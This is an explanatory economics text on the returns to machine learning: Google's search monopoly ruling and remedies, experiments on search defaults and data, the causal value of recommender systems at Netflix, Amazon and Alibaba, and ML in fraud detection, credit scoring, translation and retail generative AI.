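In August 2024, Judge Amit Mehta of the US District Court for the District of Columbia ruled that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in general web search and in the text ads beside search results (*Memorandum Opinion*, 2024). Google had paid Apple, Samsung, mobile carriers and browser makers to make it the default search engine. These payments came to $26.3 billion in 2021, almost four times Google's other search costs combined. About half of all US searches reached Google through these default agreements.

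In 2020, Google estimated internally that if it stopped being the default search engine on Apple devices, it would lose 60 to 80 per cent of its searches on them and between $28.2 billion and $32.7 billion in net revenue.

Mehta accepted that Google had the best search engine in the country, and he did not attribute its success to contracts alone. A 2021 Apple study had found Google's results more relevant than those of Microsoft's Bing almost everywhere that people search, with an especially strong lead on rare queries.

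But the contracts also helped improve Google's results, as Mehta explained in the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) on remedies. Google received nine times as many queries as all its rivals combined, and 19 times as many on mobile devices. Bing would have needed more than 17 years to collect as much click data as Google's Navboost used. Of 3.7 million different phrases searched for on Google or Bing in one week, 93 per cent appeared only on Google and 4.8 per cent only on Bing.

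How dominant Google looks depends on the sample and on what counts as a competitor. The court put Google's share of US general searches at nearly 90 per cent. Hu, Gleason and colleagues (2024), in *Market or Markets?*, found a share of 71.8 per cent in a panel of Americans whose browsing they recorded. They examined 30 narrower subject areas, where specialised sites compete with Google. In 24 of them, people began more than half their search sessions at Google.

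The court's findings on prices matter most for the return to machine learning, because Google could raise its revenue per click without improving its predictions. Its staff had several ways to adjust the ad auction, which they called "pricing knobs". One of these, squashing, narrows the gap between the predicted click-through rates of competing ads, which brings the runner-up closer to the winner and makes the winner pay more.

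In the earlier auction example, advertiser B won and paid 67 cents a click. If the platform treats advertiser A's click-through rate as 1.1 per cent instead of 1 per cent, B still wins but pays 73 cents, a tenth more, even though neither ad has become more likely to attract a click and the bids haven't risen.

Google often raised prices by 5 to 15 per cent at a time, and advertisers mistook the increases for normal auction fluctuations. The court found that Google made these changes without considering rivals' prices and mainly to increase revenue, not to charge for better ads. The advertising revenue the court examined grew from nearly $47 billion in 2014 to over $146 billion in 2021. The number of searches also grew, so these totals don't isolate the effect of higher prices.

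The remedies of September 2025 were milder than the government wanted. Google keeps its Chrome browser. It may also still pay to be the default search engine, because Mehta expected a ban to harm the companies that depend on the payments, in some cases severely. But the contracts can no longer be exclusive, and Google can't make its payments conditional on staying the default for more than a year. It must also disclose important changes to its ad auctions and give qualified competitors part of its search index and the click data behind Navboost and RankEmbed, though not the models themselves. Both sides appealed in early 2026.

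### An experiment with search users

In *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the reasons for Google's large market share. In March and April 2024 they recruited Americans who searched on desktop or laptop computers and had them install a browser extension that recorded which search engine they used. Of the 1,461 people who stayed in the study for two months, 96 per cent had started as Google users. The researchers randomly assigned these Google users to different treatments.

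| What the researchers did | Bing's share of searches during the paid period | Bing's share later |
|---|---|---|
| Control group: explained how to change bookmarks | No payment | 1% |
| Asked people to choose a default search engine and showed them how to set it | No payment | 2.5% |
| Offered $1, $10 or $25 to use Bing for two weeks, then asked people to choose | 31%, 64% and 74% | 22% across the three groups |
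| Offered $10 to use Bing for two days, then left people alone | 73% | 40% |

Nearly all the people who chose without having tried Bing picked Google, but many who had used Bing for two weeks stayed with it. Two thirds of those who chose to stay said Bing was better than they had expected, and 57 per cent said they had got used to it. Inertia also kept some people on Bing. In the group the researchers paid to use Bing for only two days, 42 per cent of those still using it at the end had forgotten to switch back or found it too much effort.

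These results suggest that being the default helps Google mainly by keeping its users from trying other search engines. A screen that asks people to choose a search engine therefore changes little, because they choose the one they know.

The researchers then estimated that Google's share of US desktop searches on Google and Bing would fall from 89 to 76 per cent if everyone paid attention, knew how good both search engines were and could switch without effort. If Bing were the default on every browser, Google's share would fall to 50 per cent. Most people do prefer Google, but often not by much. The median Chrome user would have accepted $3.20 to use Bing for two weeks.

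The 76 per cent does not measure the value of Google's ranking models, because people may also prefer Google for its maps, layout or name, and some of its quality comes from data it collected through defaults. The study also left out phones, where the court found that defaults have a stronger effect. Its participants were paid survey-takers, who may have been unusually willing to switch for $10. Microsoft supplied some of the data, three of the five researchers had worked at Microsoft Research, and another had been a litigation consultant for Google.

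Part of the experiment tested ranking directly. For half of the Google users in the $10 group, the extension reversed the order of the ordinary results on each Bing page without telling them. Clicks on the top link fell from about 24 per cent of searches to 8 per cent, and people rated Bing lower. Yet Bing's share of searches fell by only 3.4 percentage points. That fall could have been chance, but the data are also consistent with a fall of up to 9 points.

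Reversing the search results also more than doubled the rate at which people clicked on ads. A search engine might therefore earn more in the short run by showing worse results. Allcott and colleagues note that Google's internal experiments, which the court cited, suggested it would lose little revenue if quality fell significantly. A two-week test can't rule out a slower loss of reputation, but the finding makes it harder to assume that search profits come mainly from good ranking.

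### How much extra data improves results

The court called Google's scale "a cornerstone" of its success. Allcott and colleagues tried to measure the value of the data using Bing's own records. They followed queries that were new to Bing and estimated how the click-through rate of the top result changed as more people searched for the same phrase. Their estimates give this curve, where *n* is the number of searches so far:

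gain in click-through rate = 0.0056 × (n^0.0542 − 1) ÷ 0.0542

By this formula, a phrase's first 100 searches raise the click-through rate by about 2.9 percentage points, and the next 900 raise it by another 1.8. The researchers estimated that access to Google's data would raise Bing's average rate from 23.5 to 24.8 per cent. This gain is small compared with the 15 points Bing lost when the extension reversed its results, and in their model it leaves market shares almost unchanged.

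Schaefer and Sapi (2023), in *Complementarities in Learning from Data*, found a similar pattern in records from Yahoo. As the number of searches for a phrase grew from one to 5,000, its click-through rate rose by 3 to 5 percentage points, compared with about 6 by the formula above. They also found that the search engine learned faster from each query when it had more data on the people searching.

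The small average gain doesn't necessarily contradict the court. Data help most with rare phrases, and over one year, more than 38 per cent of Bing's queries were for phrases that people had searched for fewer than 100 times. Google also uses its data to test new features and to decide which pages to collect, and the study did not try to measure those benefits. Allcott and colleagues describe this part of their work as more speculative than the experiment, because it extrapolates from new queries to all the others.

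Better models can also reduce the amount of data a search engine needs. RankEmbed gives better results than Google's earlier ranking models with a hundredth of the training data. Navboost has about sixteen times as much data as Bing collects in the same period. If the earlier models used as much data as Navboost, Bing has enough queries to train a model like RankEmbed, but its data would lack many of the phrases that people type only into Google.

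### How learning and market power reinforce each other

Better search results attract users, whose clicks improve the results further. Contracts that make a search engine the default speed this up by bringing in more users and clicks. The court found that rivals answer rare queries badly because they receive fewer queries overall, and so they struggle to attract the users who would supply more.

Accurate ad prediction also helps Google pay to be the default search engine. Evidence at the trial showed that Google gave Apple 36 per cent of the revenue from searches in Apple's Safari browser. If some of those searches earned Google $100, Apple would receive $36. A rival with fewer advertisers and weaker predictions might earn only $30 from the same searches, and could not match Google's payment even by giving Apple all of it. Being the default in turn gives Google data that make its predictions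 more accurate.

When two causes work together like this, their separate effects don't add up to the total. In Allcott and colleagues' model, removing only inertia would raise Google's share by 0.2 percentage points, because slightly more Bing users than Google users would switch. Correcting only people's beliefs about quality would cut it by 9.2 points. Doing both would cut it by 13.1 points, about four more than the two separate effects combined. Those four points depend on both causes, so any rule for dividing them between the two would be arbitrary.

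Google's returns from better ranking are hard to separate from its returns from default-search contracts. A ranking improvement is worth more to a company that already receives most of the country's searches, and a default position is worth more to a company that earns more from each search. One could measure separately what Google would lose without its neural networks and without its contracts, but the two losses would probably overlap.

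Google asked the court to work out how much of its data and revenue came from the illegal contracts. Judge Mehta said no precedent required him to, and he did not attempt it. The most detailed public investigation of a search business therefore produced no estimate of how much of Google's profit came from better technology and how much from market power.

### Search revenue since AI answers

Google has put AI-written answers in its search results since 2024. AI Overviews are summaries that appear above the links, while AI Mode lets people ask follow-up questions. Neither has so far caused the fall in search revenue that some investors feared.

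Revenue from "Google Search and other" was $63.35 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 12 per cent more than a year earlier (Xinhua, *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income*, 2026). Paid clicks rose by 8 per cent and the average cost per click by 4 per cent, according to Alphabet's quarterly filing (Rijo, *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*, 2026). Together these account for the whole increase in revenue. Both measures include ads in Gmail, Google Maps and Google Play as well as search.

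Sundar Pichai, Alphabet's chief executive, said that AI was driving growth in the number of searches, which was rising at its fastest rate in five years. Yet revenue growth slowed from 17 per cent in the second quarter. Growth in paid clicks slowed too, to 8 per cent in the third quarter, compared with 11 per cent over the first nine months of the year. The extra searches were evidently not bringing in ad clicks at the usual rate. Alphabet doesn't publish the number of searches, so outsiders can't calculate the change in that rate.

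There are two likely explanations. People may be asking new questions that never had much advertising value, such as requests for help with homework, in which case Google gains searches and loses little. Or AI answers may be satisfying people who would otherwise have clicked on an ad, in which case Google loses advertising revenue. The Pew Research Center found in 2025 that Americans clicked on an ordinary link in 8 per cent of visits to Google pages with an AI summary, compared with 15 per cent of visits to pages without one. But Google shows summaries for some kinds of question more than others, so the summaries may not account for the whole difference, and the comparison did not measure clicks on ads.

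Part of the slowdown also comes from a harder comparison with 2025, when search revenue growth rose from about 12 per cent in the second quarter to 15 per cent in the third. Two-year growth slowed only from about 31 per cent to 28 per cent.

In the July *Q2 2026 earnings call*, Pichai (2026) credited AI Overviews and AI Mode with an "incremental increase" in searches. Google could test this by withholding the features from a random group of users, but Pichai gave no figure and described no such test. He also said that search use had reached a record during the football World Cup, an event that would have increased searches even without AI.

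### The cost of AI answers and the revenue from chatbot ads

An AI answer costs more to produce than a page of links. In 2023 Alphabet's chairman, John Hennessy, told Reuters that an exchange with a large language model probably cost ten times as much as an ordinary search. Google said in October 2024 that it had cut the cost of AI answers in search by more than 90 per cent in 18 months, and Pichai said in July 2026 that the cost of an AI Mode response was at its lowest since launch. Google did not give the actual cost either time.

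Google said in 2025 that it handled more than 5 trillion searches a year, and its search revenue that year was about $225 billion, so it earned at most about 4.5 cents per search on average. If an AI answer cost one cent, it would use up more than a fifth of that. Even if the cost per answer falls, the total cost may not, because AI Mode now has more than a billion monthly users.

Google said in 2025 that searches with AI Overviews brought in advertising revenue at about the same rate as other searches, but it published no figures to support this. Alphabet also doesn't report a separate profit for search, so its accounts don't show whether AI answers have lowered search's profit margin.

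Chatbots outside Google have earned very little from advertising compared with Google Search. OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States in February 2026, on its free and cheapest paid plans. In late March, less than two months into the test, it said the ads were bringing in revenue at an annual rate of more than $100 million. Google Search takes in $100 million every three and a half hours at its third-quarter pace. The March figure is a poor guide to what the ads earned later in the year, because the test was so new. OpenAI reportedly told investors in the spring that it expected about $2.5 billion from ads in 2026, which would be around 1 per cent of Google's search revenue.

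Google's advantages in search may not carry over fully to chatbots. The court found that Google's Gemini app was not clearly more accurate than rival chatbots, and saw little evidence that search data had given it an advantage. Mehta therefore did not make Google share the data it uses to train the models behind Gemini. But he applied the ban on exclusive contracts to Gemini, so that Google could not use them to secure its position in chatbots as it had in search.

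## Recommendation: choosing what people watch and buy

A recommender system predicts what someone might want before they search for it, using records of what they and other people have watched, bought or skipped. Netflix uses one to arrange its home page, Amazon to suggest products, and TikTok to choose nearly every video it plays. Companies can easily count the sales and viewing that begin with a recommendation, but it is much harder to find out how much would have happened anyway. The few published attempts to measure this suggest that a large share would have.

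### How a recommender system works

Most large services choose what to recommend in three steps, much as Meta does with advertisements. The first step cuts a large catalogue to a few hundred candidates. One common method for this step, matrix factorisation, gives every person and every item a short list of numbers learned from past behaviour. The service multiplies each number in the person's list by the matching number in the item's list, then adds the results to get a score. The numbers rarely have a clear meaning in practice, but if the first stood for comedy and the second for violence, a person with (0.9, −0.5) and a film with (0.8, 0.2) would score 0.72 − 0.10 = 0.62.

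A larger model then predicts engagement, meaning what the person would do with each candidate, such as play it, finish it or buy it. The service combines these predictions into one score. In 2021 the New York Times described an internal TikTok document that gave a simplified formula:

score = P(like) × V(like) + P(comment) × V(comment) + E(playtime) × V(playtime) + P(play) × V(play)

P is a predicted probability, E is an expected amount, and V is the value TikTok puts on each kind of response. TikTok sets those values as a business decision, and they can change the order in which videos rank. Suppose someone is expected to watch video A for 20 seconds, with a 2 per cent chance of liking it, and video B for 15 seconds, with a 10 per cent chance. If a like counts as much as 30 seconds of viewing, A ranks higher, with a score of 20.6 to B's 18. If a like counts as much as 100 seconds, B ranks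 higher, with 25 to A's 22.

In the final ranking, the service arranges the whole page. *The Netflix Recommender System* (Gomez-Uribe and Hunt, 2015) described a home page of about 40 rows with up to 75 videos each. Netflix's software picked the rows from tens of thousands of candidates. It balanced relevance against variety, because households often share an account and the same person wants different things on different evenings. A typical member lost interest after 60 to 90 seconds of browsing, so the first screen or two mattered most.

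People are poor judges of which recommendations will work. In an A/B test, Netflix compared two lists of programmes similar to *House of Cards*. The list that included the British original seemed more relevant, but the one that favoured popular titles did better.

### How recommendations earn money

Services that sell advertising, like Meta, earn more when people stay longer. If a service earns 30 cents from an hour of viewing and better recommendations add three minutes, it earns up to 1.5 cents more. The gain is smaller if the extra advertising space lowers the price of each ad.

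A subscription service earns more when fewer people cancel, but earns nothing directly from an extra hour of viewing. If 4 per cent of subscribers leave each month, the average subscriber stays for 25 months (1 ÷ 0.04) and, at $10 a month, pays $250 in total. If this monthly rate, known as churn, falls to 3 per cent, the average subscriber stays for about 33 months and pays $333.

A retailer gains from recommendations when customers buy more than they otherwise would, or buy something more profitable. If a shopper buys a recommended pair of gloves instead of another pair at the same price and margin, the retailer gains nothing, although it will record the sale as coming from a recommendation.

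### What Netflix's recommendations are worth

Gomez-Uribe and Hunt, who both worked at Netflix, estimated that personalisation and recommendations together saved the company more than $1 billion a year, or about 15 per cent of its 2015 revenue of $6.8 billion. They explained their reasoning but did not show a calculation. They wrote that Netflix had reduced churn by several percentage points over years of development, so it kept more subscription revenue and had fewer members to replace.

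The $1 billion figure is plausible. Netflix had about 65 million members, so if monthly churn had been three percentage points higher, it would have lost roughly another 23 million members a year. The $1 billion comes to about $43 for each of them, or between four and five months of a standard US subscription. But Gomez-Uribe and Hunt did not say exactly how far churn had fallen, how they separated the effect of recommendations from that of better programmes, or what kind of home page they used for comparison.

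Netflix could not easily have checked the total by adding up the results of its experiments. Retention was already so high that few changes to an algorithm moved it by even 0.1 percentage points, and detecting a change that small could take two million members in each test group. Netflix found more improvements that raised viewing than ones that measurably reduced cancellations.

Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2025), in *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, estimated the effect on viewing instead. They modelled what two million US members chose to watch, if anything, on each of 35 days in early 2025. In simplified form, the model gives every title a value for every person:

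value = match with the person's tastes + bonus if Netflix recommends it + chance

The person watches the title they value most, or nothing if they value doing something else more. Netflix recommends titles to people who would probably like them anyway, which makes it hard to separate taste from the effect of the recommendation. To do so, the researchers used the random variation that Netflix puts into its recommendations in order to learn.

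The researchers checked the model against an experiment with eight groups of about a million users each, in which Netflix showed some kinds of programme more often and others less. The model's predictions of what people would switch to had a correlation of 0.86 with what they did switch to. The researchers then simulated replacing Netflix's system with three simpler ones.

| Replacement | Change in engagement | Change in concentration of viewing |
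|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorisation | −4% | +37.5% |
| The same popular titles for everyone | −12% | +42.5% |
| Random titles | −16% | −2.5% |

Engagement here is the chance that a member watches anything on a given day. Concentration is the sum of the titles' squared shares of viewing, and it rises when a few titles attract most of the audience.

Gomez-Uribe and Hunt wrote that recommendations influenced about 80 per cent of viewing hours, but in the simulation, replacing the recommendations with a list of popular titles cuts engagement by only 12 per cent. Many people would still watch a popular title, search for one they had in mind, or continue a series they had started.

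Matrix factorisation, the approach Netflix used in 2015, accounts for two thirds of the current system's advantage over the popularity list, and newer methods account for the rest. The researchers used a basic version of matrix factorisation, so a well-tuned one might account for more. According to Zielnicki and colleagues, Netflix's internal estimates imply that losing the newer methods would still cost about as much as the 2015 figure. At $1 billion, that would be about 2 per cent of Netflix's 2025 revenue of $45 billion.

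The simulated losses are probably too small, because the model assumes that members would respond to recommendations as readily as they do now even if the recommendations became much worse. Members would probably learn to ignore bad recommendations.

Simple counts of how often people watch recommended titles overstate the effect of the recommendations. Someone to whom Netflix recommends a title is far more likely to watch it than an average member who doesn't get the recommendation. In the model, about 51 per cent of that difference arises because Netflix picks people who were more likely to watch the title anyway. Another 42 per cent comes from picking people on whom a recommendation has an unusually large effect. Only 7 per cent is the effect that recommending the title would have on an average member.

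Aridor, Chou and colleagues (2026), in *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption*, analysed a Netflix experiment on 8.6 million subscribers between February and April 2025. One group kept the existing recommendation algorithms for 60 days while the other received each improvement as Netflix released it. The improvements raised viewing hours by 0.37 per cent and the number of days on which people watched something by 0.21 per cent.

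That second gain is about three times what 60 days would have produced if the 4 per cent had built up evenly over a decade. Progress may have sped up, or the model may understate the decade's gains. Some improvements may also wear off or overlap with later ones, in which case adding up the results of short tests would exaggerate the total.

The improvements also moved viewing away from the most popular 5 per cent of titles and towards moderately popular ones. This can help Netflix financially if people watch more of the programmes it has already paid for, but Aridor and colleagues did not estimate the effect on costs or revenue.

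### The claim that recommendations produce 35 per cent of Amazon's sales

The best-known figure about recommendations, that they produce 35 per cent of Amazon's sales, has much weaker support. It goes back at least to December 2006, when Greg Linden, who had helped to build Amazon's recommendation system, quoted it in a blog post, *35% of sales from recommendations* (Linden, 2006). He took it from an article by the journalist Matt Marshall about a start-up called Aggregate Knowledge. Marshall attributed the figure to Amazon, but the sentence Linden quoted gives no date or method. Linden himself said that personalisation was responsible for well over 20 per cent of sales when he left Amazon in 2002.

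*How retailers can keep up with consumers* (MacKenzie, Meyer and Noble, 2013), written for the consultancy McKinsey, repeated the Amazon figure along with a claim that 75 per cent of viewing on Netflix came from recommendations. It cited no source for either number. The Amazon figure is now at least 20 years old, and the company has never publicly explained how it was calculated. Amazon probably counted every purchase that followed a click on a recommendation, in which case the total includes things customers would have bought anyway.

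*Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data* (Sharma, Hofman and Watts, 2015) gives the example of someone who visits Amazon for winter gloves and clicks on a recommended hat. That person probably wanted winter clothes and might have searched for a hat without the recommendation.

To find out how often this happens, the researchers looked for products that suddenly attracted many more visitors. But whatever caused the rise could also have increased interest in the recommended products. When the writer George Saunders appeared on television to promote a new book, for example, some viewers would have looked for his older books even without a recommendation. The researchers therefore kept only cases in which direct traffic to the recommended products stayed roughly constant. Any extra visits that came through recommendations were then probably caused by them.

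Suppose a book's page normally gets 100 visits a day, and 12 of the visitors click on a recommended book. One day a review brings 1,000 extra visitors, who make 30 extra clicks on the recommendation, or three per 100 visits. At that rate, the recommendation causes about three of the 12 clicks on an ordinary day, and the other nine visitors would probably have reached the recommended book some other way.

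The real results were close to this example. Using nine months of browsing records from 2.1 million people, Sharma and colleagues found more than 4,000 suitable cases. About 3 per cent of the extra visitors clicked on a recommendation, and at least 75 per cent of ordinary recommendation clicks would probably have happened anyway. About 30 per cent of Amazon page views in the data came from clicks on recommendations, but by this estimate recommendations caused only about 8 per cent. The researchers point to a similar result from an experiment with 600,000 users of a Latin American shopping site, where recommendations raised page views per user by 5 to 9 per cent.

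The study doesn't justify taking a quarter of 35 per cent to get about 9 per cent of Amazon's sales. The researchers could identify page views, not purchases. They studied only the list headed "Customers who bought this also bought", which Amazon did not tailor to each visitor, and their sample over-represented popular products and e-books. Requiring steady demand also favoured products with less interesting recommendations, which would make recommendations look less effective. But the researchers expected removing every recommendation from Amazon to have a smaller effect than they estimated, because shoppers would search harder.

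### Removing personal data at Alibaba

Alibaba, the Chinese online shopping company, is one of the few retailers that have let researchers take personalised recommendations away from customers and publish the results. To imitate a strict privacy law, Sun, Yuan and colleagues, in *The Value of Personal Data in Internet Commerce*, stopped the home page's recommendation algorithm from using the personal data of 555,800 randomly chosen customers. The algorithm then concentrated its suggestions on fewer products. Customers engaged with the recommendations less and bought less, and sellers of niche products suffered disproportionately.

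Random assignment makes this good evidence that personal data helped Alibaba sell goods through its home page. Three of the five researchers worked at Alibaba, which had an interest in showing that privacy rules are costly. Alibaba may also still make a sale lost on the home page, since the customer can search for the product.

The long-run value of the data could be larger or smaller than a short test suggests, because Alibaba's customers were used to a home page that reflected their tastes. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt describe the same problem at Netflix, where tests on existing members often measured their reaction to a change rather than the quality of the new version. Netflix therefore preferred to test on new members.

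Over a longer period, the loss might shrink if customers learned to search more or engineers built a better system that needed no personal data. But customers who kept seeing irrelevant products might also stop opening the app, and sellers of unusual goods might leave once they could no longer find buyers. An experiment on a small part of Alibaba's customers can't measure how sellers would respond to a rule that covered everyone.

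### Short video

Short-video apps depend on recommendations more heavily than Netflix or Amazon do. Users mostly watch whatever the app plays next, and each swipe gives it new data within seconds. The main services are TikTok and its Chinese counterpart Douyin, both developed by ByteDance, along with Meta's Reels and YouTube's Shorts.

YouTube earned $11.2 billion from advertising in the third quarter of 2026, 9 per cent more than a year earlier (Cobb, 2026, *YouTube Ad Revenue Jumps 9% in Third Quarter*). Meta said in October 2025 that Reels had passed an annual run rate of $50 billion (PYMNTS, 2025, *Meta Flags Bigger 2026 AI Buildout as 'Superintelligence' Drive Accelerates*). ByteDance is private and publishes no full accounts, but Reuters reported that its revenue was about $48 billion in the second quarter of 2025, roughly the same as Meta's. These figures are not directly comparable,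 because YouTube's is quarterly advertising revenue, Reels' is an annual run rate and ByteDance's is quarterly revenue for the whole company.

| Business | Period | Revenue per quarter | What it includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube | Third quarter of 2026 | $11.2 billion | Ads on long and short videos, but not subscriptions |
| Reels | October 2025 | More than $12.5 billion, from the run rate | Ads that Meta attributes to Reels |
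| ByteDance | Second quarter of 2025 | About $48 billion | The whole company, including online shopping |

The Reels run rate was about a quarter of Meta's advertising revenue at the time. The revenue Reels added was less than the run rate, because Reels took some viewing time from other parts of Facebook and Instagram, where Meta also showed ads and, in 2022, earned more per minute.

PYMNTS reported that the time people spent watching video on Instagram had risen by more than 30 per cent in a year. Better ranking probably contributed, but new users, more videos and changes to the app's design could have too. Meta tied a 10 per cent rise in time spent on Threads, its text-based app, more closely to recent ranking adjustments. Threads carried few ads, so the extra time would have brought in little money.

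The best public evidence that ranking increases the time people spend on a platform comes from ordinary social media feeds. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment that showed some Facebook and Instagram users posts in chronological order for three months in 2020. Those users spent substantially less time on both platforms. The experiment did not measure advertising revenue, and Reels had just launched at the time.

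Better recommendations can reduce YouTube's advertising revenue by persuading heavy viewers to subscribe to YouTube Music or Premium, which remove most ads. YouTube gains a monthly fee from each of these viewers. The two services have more than 150 million subscribers. Alphabet doesn't publish an estimate of how much ranking contributes to advertising or subscription revenue.

### Whether more engagement leaves users better off

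Recommendations can raise a company's profit without benefiting its users. Subscription services are somewhat protected against this because members can cancel if they feel they are wasting their time. A service that sells advertising earns money from every extra minute people spend on it, even if they later regret that time.

The Netflix holdout experiment suggests that better recommendations helped viewers. People with the improved algorithms watched 1.3 per cent more titles for at least 30 minutes, or to the end if shorter, on the day they first tried them. They also gave 0.57 per cent more positive ratings. The average title was no better, and was slightly worse on two of the measures. Aridor and colleagues thought this might be because people tried titles they would not otherwise have watched. Watching and rating are imperfect measures of benefit, and all six researchers worked at Netflix.

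*The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), by Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues, reports contrary evidence from an experiment on Facebook. The researchers paid randomly chosen users to deactivate their accounts for four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. Deactivation freed about an hour a day on average and slightly improved self-reported well-being, by 0.09 standard deviations. People continued to use Facebook less after the payments ended, so they had evidently been spending more time there than they would choose after a break.

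The Facebook experiment removed messages, groups and news from friends as well as recommendations, so it can't show whether ranking was responsible. It also took place before short video became a large part of Facebook. A more direct test would change only the ranking and ask people some months later whether they were glad of the time they had spent.

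## Machine learning inside other businesses and software

Most companies don't sell advertising or recommend videos. Any profit they make from machine learning comes from losing less money, selling more, charging higher prices or needing less labour. Software companies also profit by adding AI features to products that these businesses already buy. Few companies have published experiments, and those experiments usually measure sales or time saved rather than profit.

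### Payment fraud

Banks, card networks and online shops use models to estimate the chance that a payment is fraudulent. The inputs include the amount, the delivery address and the number of cards recently tried on the same device. The business then accepts the payment, blocks it or asks for more proof of identity.

Suppose an online shop receives 100,000 orders a month, each for $100, and 500 of them are fraudulent. The goods in each order cost the shop $80, so a legitimate order earns it $20. When a thief uses a stolen card, the shop must refund the cardholder, loses the goods and pays a $20 fee, so each fraud costs it $100. A model sorts the orders into four groups by risk.

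| Risk | Fraudulent orders | Good orders | Loss avoided by blocking | Profit given up by blocking | Net effect of blocking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 200 | 100 | $20,000 | $2,000 | +$18,000 |
| Medium | 100 | 200 | $10,000 | $4,000 | +$6,000 |
| Low | 100 | 700 | $10,000 | $14,000 | −$4,000 |
| Very low | 100 | 98,500 | $10,000 | $1,970,000 | −$1,960,000 |

The shop does best by blocking the high-risk and medium-risk orders, which gains it $24,000 a month. If it blocked the low-risk group as well, it would catch 400 frauds instead of 300 but earn $4,000 less. Blocking an order pays when

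p × loss from a fraud > (1 − p) × profit from a good order

where p is the chance that the order is fraudulent. For this shop, that means blocking any order with more than a one in six chance of fraud. A shop that earned only $5 on a $100 order would lose $115 to each fraud, so it should block anything above one in 24.

The right threshold also depends on whether wrongly blocked customers come back. If each of them takes $40 of future profit to another shop, a mistake costs $60 instead of $20, and blocking the medium-risk group now loses $2,000.

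To find the model's return, the shop has to compare it with what it used before. Suppose hand-written rules caught the same 300 frauds but blocked 1,200 good orders. Those rules were worth $6,000 a month, so the model adds $18,000, minus the cost of running it, even though the shop catches no more fraud.

Companies that sell fraud detection tend to publish how much fraud they stopped. Visa said it prevented $40 billion of fraudulent activity in the year to September 2023. A total like this leaves out the profit lost on good payments that were wrongly declined. If a thief tries the same card at five shops, the total may include all five attempts. It also includes fraud that a much simpler system would have caught. Much of the benefit goes to the banks and shops that would have borne the losses, while Visa earns fees for its fraud services.

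A business can't easily check its own model either, because it rarely learns whether a payment it blocked was genuine. It can accept a small random share of the payments it would otherwise block and see how many prove fraudulent. It loses some money to fraud but can estimate how many good customers it has been turning away.

### Credit scoring

Lenders face the same kind of choice. If a loan earns $800 when the borrower repays and loses $5,000 when the borrower defaults, lending pays only when the chance of default is below about 14 per cent. A more accurate credit score helps a lender refuse loans that would lose money and approve good borrowers whom a cruder score would reject.

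*The Impact of Credit Scoring on Consumer Lending* (Einav, Jenkins and Levin, 2013) studies a large American car-finance company that began to score its applicants automatically. The paper estimates that scoring raised profit by roughly $1,000 per loan. About half the gain came from screening out risky borrowers and half from offering larger loans to safer ones. The scores mainly replaced the varying judgement of staff at individual dealerships, so a lender that already uses a statistical score would probably gain much less from switching to a newer machine learning model.

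In *Consumer Credit-Risk Models via Machine-Learning Algorithms*, Khandani, Kim and Lo (2010) applied machine learning to a bank's transaction records and credit reports to predict which customers would fall behind on their credit cards. They estimated that cutting those customers' credit limits in time would have saved the bank 6 to 25 per cent of its losses. The estimate was calculated from past data, so it depended on assumptions about how much the customers would have borrowed before defaulting and how much profit the bank would have lost by cutting the limits of customers who would have paid.

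A lender keeps less of the gain once its rivals have similar models. The lenders then compete for the same safe borrowers by lowering interest rates, so those borrowers receive much of the benefit. Each lender still needs a good model, because a lender with a worse one will attract the applicants its rivals have correctly refused.

### Machine translation at eBay

Better predictions can also lead to sales that would not otherwise have happened. In 2014 eBay introduced its own translation system for shoppers in Spanish-speaking Latin America. According to NBER's *AI Improves Translation, Facilitates International Trade*, the system translates search queries, so a shopper who types in Spanish can find goods an American seller has described in English.

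In *Does machine translation affect international trade?*, Brynjolfsson, Hui and Liu estimated that the system raised US exports on eBay to these countries by 10.9 per cent. They measured how much more these exports grew than US exports to countries where eBay had not introduced the system. Brynjolfsson told SciTechDaily that the system increased trade in these goods as much as making the world 26 per cent smaller would.

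The method assumes that exports to the two sets of countries would otherwise have grown at the same rate. eBay did not choose the countries at random, so this assumption could be wrong. Exports rose most for products where language matters more, such as those with longer titles, so translation is the most likely cause. The size of the effect is less certain, since the 2018 working paper by Brynjolfsson, Hui and Liu put the increase in the quantity of exports at 17.5 per cent. eBay had already been using Microsoft's Bing translator, so the estimate measures the value of improving translation rather than introducing it.

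eBay's own gain was much smaller than the extra trade. A marketplace that charges a 10 per cent commission earns $10 from an extra $100 of exports. It earns nothing extra if the shopper would otherwise have spent the $100 with another seller on the same site.

### Seven uses of generative AI at an online retailer

*Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (Fang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reports stronger evidence, because the company in the study assigned customers or products at random. The unnamed company, which runs one of the world's largest cross-border shopping platforms, tested generative AI in seven parts of its business between September 2023 and June 2024.

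| Use of generative AI | What the control group had | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot for questions before a purchase | A message that no help was available | Sales up 16.3% |
| Translating and refining search queries | Basic translation | Sales up 2.9% |
| Writing product descriptions | Existing descriptions, if any | Sales up 2.1% |
| Writing marketing messages for phones | Messages written by staff | Sales up 1.6%, which could be chance |
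| Rewriting product titles for Google ads | Sellers' own titles | Sales down 4.5%, which could be chance |
| Contesting disputed card payments | Outsourced workers | Success rate up 15% |
| Translating live customer-service chats | Agents in the Philippines replying in English | Customer satisfaction up 5.2% |

The chatbot had the largest effect partly because it was compared with offering no help. In another comparison, customers served by the chatbot with human agents as back-up spent 11.5 per cent more than customers served by human agents alone, although the statistical evidence for that difference was weak. The chatbot on its own did about as well as human agents. A shop that already answers its customers' questions should therefore expect a gain of less than 16.3 per cent, though it might save on wages.

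The gain from product descriptions also depended on what the business had before. In the English-language test, sales rose by 6.5 per cent for products that had started with fewer than 50 words of description, but did not measurably rise for products that had started with longer descriptions.

The two advertising uses had no clear effect on sales, for different reasons. The marketing messages persuaded slightly more people to buy, but so few people bought after a message that the test could not measure total spending precisely. Only about 40 per cent of the treatment group received AI-written messages, which also diluted the effect. The Google ads received fewer views and clicks when AI wrote their titles. Fang and colleagues suggest that the model, which had not been trained for this task, left out words that shoppers search for.

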